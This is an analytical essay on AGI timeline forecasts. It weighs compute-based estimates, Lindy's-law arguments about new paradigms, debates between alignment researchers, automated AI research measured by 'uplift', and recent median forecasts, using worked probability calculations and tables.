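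Erdil had another reason for forecasting 20 years. He thinks AI will at first need at least as much computation as the people it replaces. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations a second, as many as four million brains at 10^15 each. If the price of computation keeps falling at its present rate and the world eventually spends $10 trillion a year on it, the world's computers will have about ten times the capacity of all human brains in 20 years. Much like Cotra's anchors, this estimate depends on the uncertain figure for the brain. It doesn't assume that AI will keep using the transformer, although a far more efficient method would bring the date forward.

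### Alexander's case that a new paradigm barely delays AGI

In Astral Codex Ten's post on new paradigms, Scott Alexander answers people who say that AGI is too far away to worry about because language models can never become AGI and a new paradigm is needed. He grants the claim about language models for the sake of argument, then uses Lindy's law to estimate when a new paradigm might arrive. Transformers are nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within five. Since people who think language models are enough also tend to expect AGI in three to five years, he concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to feel safe.

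His calculations are correct for a = 1, where the chance that a method t years old loses its lead within s years is s/(t + s). This chance reaches one quarter when s is t/3, which is 3 years for transformers and 5.3 for deep learning. With a = 2 the waits would be 1.4 and 2.5 years, and with a = 1/2 they would be 7 and 12.4. With a = 1, the formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next transformer and more than 48 for the next deep learning. The possibility of such long waits doesn't weaken his argument, because he is only trying to show that nobody should be sure of one.

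Whether important advances arrive at a steady rate matters more. Alexander expects them to come faster than Lindy's law implies, because the number of researchers keeps growing and AI will soon add to it. He admits that the easiest discoveries may already have been made. The landmarks he lists seem to come faster over time, with gaps of 43, 7, 5 and 2 years since 1967, but any list of a technology's ancestors will show this pattern, because recent small steps still look like landmarks, while people have forgotten the small steps of the 1980s or no longer count them.

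A more serious problem is that the next big advance might not be the one AGI needs. The transformer was a huge advance, but if LeCun is right it didn't supply the missing ability. Suppose only a fraction q of advances of that size would do so, and the others leave the search where it was. With a = 1, the chance of getting the right one within s years is

qs/(t + qs)

If q is one third, the chance for transformers over three years falls from 25% to 10%, and reaching a 25% chance takes nine years instead of three. The median wait rises to 27 years. The needed advance could also be smaller than the transformer, in which case it should come sooner. Nobody knows q, and the critics of language models disagree about what is missing, so at most one or two of their proposals can be exactly right.

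Alexander also assumes that laboratories could quickly scale up a new method, because the chips for it already exist. The formula's result depends on how long this takes, though less than it depends on q. With no delay, the formula would give a 51% chance of a working successor to transformers by the end of 2036. With a five-year delay, like the one between the transformer and ChatGPT, the discovery would have to come by the end of 2031, and the chance would be 34%.

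### How fast a new method can mature

In a 2025 online debate, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, responded to an essay that called AGI by 2032 extremely unlikely. According to the essay, even if somebody soon found the right successor to language models, turning it into AGI would almost certainly take more than seven years. Byrnes agrees that language models won't become AGI and accepted most of the essay, but he thought this estimate was far too confident.

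He asked readers to imagine hearing a forecast in 2018 that a method described in only one or two obscure papers would, within seven years, attract hundreds of billions of dollars in company spending and solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Almost anyone would have called that absurd, but it came true for language models. He would start from roughly even odds that a new method takes less than seven years, since some developments in AI have taken less and others more. Researchers working on a new method would also have much more compute than in 2018, and better software for running large experiments.

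The essay's author replied that language models still weren't AGI after seven years. Even people who expect them to become AGI usually predict another two to seven years, for a total of 9 to 14. Other choices of start and end give much longer waits. Backpropagation took 41 years to get from its invention in 1970 to the breakthrough in image recognition, and LeCun expected his 2022 research plan to take at least a decade. The author added that unusual ideas in AI attract little funding, so the right paper might already exist with nobody working on it.

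Byrnes answered that the seven years should be counted from the last obscure paper on a method, just before it becomes impressive, rather than from the first. Researchers have worked on some alternatives for decades, and one of them could be close to that point without outsiders noticing. This is fair, but the seven years then exclude the unknown time before a method gets noticed, which matters just as much to a forecast as the time after.

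The 41 years of backpropagation also support Byrnes's position more than they seem to, because a successor that runs on existing chips wouldn't face most of that wait. Neither history justifies near-certainty, and the two positions are closer than they looked. Byrnes said he wouldn't have objected to a figure below 20%, and the author preferred not to give a number for this step.

### Whether past progress justifies the extrapolation

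*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a 2025 dialogue between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both write about AI alignment. Demski had given AGI a 60% chance by 2030, and Benson-Tilsen asked why anyone should extrapolate AI progress to AGI. He accepted that AI systems could do more tasks every year, but he wanted a reason to think this would extend to original work. He argued that children largely form the concept of a chair for themselves and then learn the word for it, whereas language models mostly copy concepts from people.

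He thinks general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers have found most of them. Someone who doesn't know how many are missing should spread the probability of AGI over many decades. He gave the work of the leading laboratories less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030.

Demski replied that the laboratories had already changed their methods twice when the old ones were reaching a limit. Pretraining can teach a model at best what people write down in large quantities. Training on human ratings raised that limit to what people can recognise as a good answer, even if they couldn't have written it. Reasoning training raised it again, to whatever a program can check. He expected similar changes in the next four years. He argued that researchers can keep fixing weaknesses because they lose only time when an attempt to make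 AI more capable fails, and they can try again. They might not have to fix them all themselves if AI became good enough at research to continue the work.

These changes are good evidence that laboratories can improve a training recipe, but weaker evidence about the kind of idea Benson-Tilsen has in mind, which he thinks most researchers never have. He said that working three times as fast on the wrong problem wouldn't help. Since then the evidence has moved somewhat in Demski's favour. Both men agreed in 2025 that models handled textbook mathematics well and did badly on questions that departed from it, and a year later the AI100 panel found AI already transforming mathematics. But mathematicians can check a proof, so success in mathematics may not carry over to forming new concepts in a field without clear tests.

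Benson-Tilsen also asked why the chance of AGI should be so high before 2030 and then drop. A 60% chance over five years equals about 17% a year, and if that rate continued, the total would reach 84% by 2035. Demski gave two reasons to expect a drop: compute can't keep growing as fast after about 2030, and if AGI hasn't arrived by then, that will be evidence against deep learning.

An example with invented figures shows how strong this second effect can be. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that deep learning can produce AGI, and thinks that, if it can, it will do so by 2030 with a probability of 6/7. That makes 60% overall. If 2030 passes without AGI, the 70% should fall to

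(0.7 × 1/7)/0.4 = 25%

Someone this confident in the present method should therefore change their mind quickly if it fails to deliver.

### When AI does the research

Automated AI research could speed up whatever researchers are working on, including a replacement for deep learning. If AI tripled the pace of research from now on, the next ten years would contain 30 years of research at the current pace. If every unit of research were also equally likely to displace the leading method, deep learning's chance of leading throughout the decade would drop from 58% to 32%. The chance would drop less if AI systems mostly improved deep learning. Capabilities would rise faster in both cases, so automated research makes progress more likely even though it makes deep learning less certain to persist.

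Faster programming speeds up research by a smaller factor. If programming takes 40% of a project's time (an invented figure) and AI doubles its speed, the project takes 80% as long, which is a speedup of 1.25. Even instant programming would raise this only to 1.67, because someone still has to choose experiments and wait for the results. Erdil thinks the supply of compute for experiments would soon limit progress, however many AI researchers there were. He also thinks many important improvements work only at large scale, so nobody can discover them through small experiments. He gave a 10% chance that, at some point within ten years, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

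The AI Futures Project now prefers to forecast the automated coder from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings

or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028. The subtraction makes sense because an uplift of 1 means no help at all.

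Even the present value of uplift is uncertain. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, staff estimated a factor of about 4 on average. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study of programmers, but thought this was too low because those who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for research work as a whole. With Kokotajlo's other figures unchanged, starting from 4 would move his forecast for the automated coder forward to September 2027, and starting from 1.04 would delay it to spring 2030.

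The doubling time is just as doubtful. It relies on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months. But the lower number is the median answer of 30 heavy users of its programming tool, and the higher one is an average from a later survey. METR also found in earlier work that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo rightly points out that a constant bias wouldn't explain the rise, but enthusiasm may well have grown as the models improved. METR's estimate that progress inside Anthropic has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is based on results instead of opinions, but it can't show how much of the increase came from AI doing research.

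Uplift in programming also leaves out what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. Brendan Halstead, a member of the group, mentions preliminary results from the evaluation organisation P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. P-Zero hadn't published the results by August. Taste may matter more for finding a successor to deep learning than for improving deep learning, because a new approach may not score well for years.

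Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date for the automated coder. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. All three forecasts also extrapolate from the same few years of rapid progress, so a plateau would make them all wrong.

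### A calculation with three branches

A forecaster can combine these considerations by asking what happens to today's large language models before transformative AI arrives or 2036 ends, whichever comes first. They might keep leading and improving, plateau with no successor, or lose their lead to a better method. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| What happens | Probability | Chance of transformative AI by 2036 in this case | Contribution |
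|---|---|---|---|
| The method persists and improves | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| It plateaus without a successor | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| A better method replaces it | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Total | 100% | | 38% |

The total depends most on the chance of success if the method persists. Lowering that chance from 50% to 20% reduces the total to 23%, and raising it to 80% increases the total to 53%. LeCun and Kokotajlo disagree most about this number because it combines whether the method is sufficient with how quickly it would succeed. Varying the chance of success after a replacement from 20% to 80% changes the total less, from 32% to 50%.

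Doubling the probability of a plateau from 20% to 40%, and shrinking the other two probabilities in proportion, lowers the total to 30%. Halving it to 10% raises the total to 42%. Kokotajlo has put the chance of a long plateau at 10 to 20%, so he would see little reason to raise it above 20%.

With these numbers, the chance that the method persists hardly affects the total. Moving the 30% from replacement to persistence would raise the total only to 41%, and moving all of persistence to replacement would lower it to 33%. The difference is small because the table gives a new method nearly as good a chance as the old one. Someone who agrees with Byrnes's opponent that new methods take a long time to mature might put that chance at 10%. The total would then be 41% if the whole 80% went to persistence and 9% if it all went to replacement. How much persistence matters to a forecast therefore depends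 on how long a successor would take to become useful, and Alexander disagrees with the essay about that.

### The latest dates

The table gives recent medians for the main forecasts, along with two older reference points. The milestones differ, and only some would count as transformative AI.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 | July 2026 |
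| Halstead | Automated coder | Before 2030 (60% by January 2030) | August 2026 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | About early 2031 | April 2026 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, combined | AGI | 2030 | December 2025 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 | April 2025 |
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 | 2023 |
| The same survey | Full automation of all occupations | 2116 | 2023 |

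Kokotajlo gave his date in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. It moved Lifland's from mid-2032 by a similar amount, which gives the approximate date in the table. The group shortened its timelines slightly more in August and had published no further update by 24 November. Halstead lowered his model's 70% to 60% because he thought the model was overconfident.

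The group's dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed development, the dates could all turn out too early even if the method was sound. The members' forecasts also haven't converged as evidence has accumulated. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noted that Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was less than two and a half years away, yet the gap between his forecast and Lifland's hadn't narrowed. One author agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

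Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave forecasts for two related questions that differed by even more. Their median dates for machines that outperform people at every task and for the automation of every occupation are 69 years apart, although a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job.
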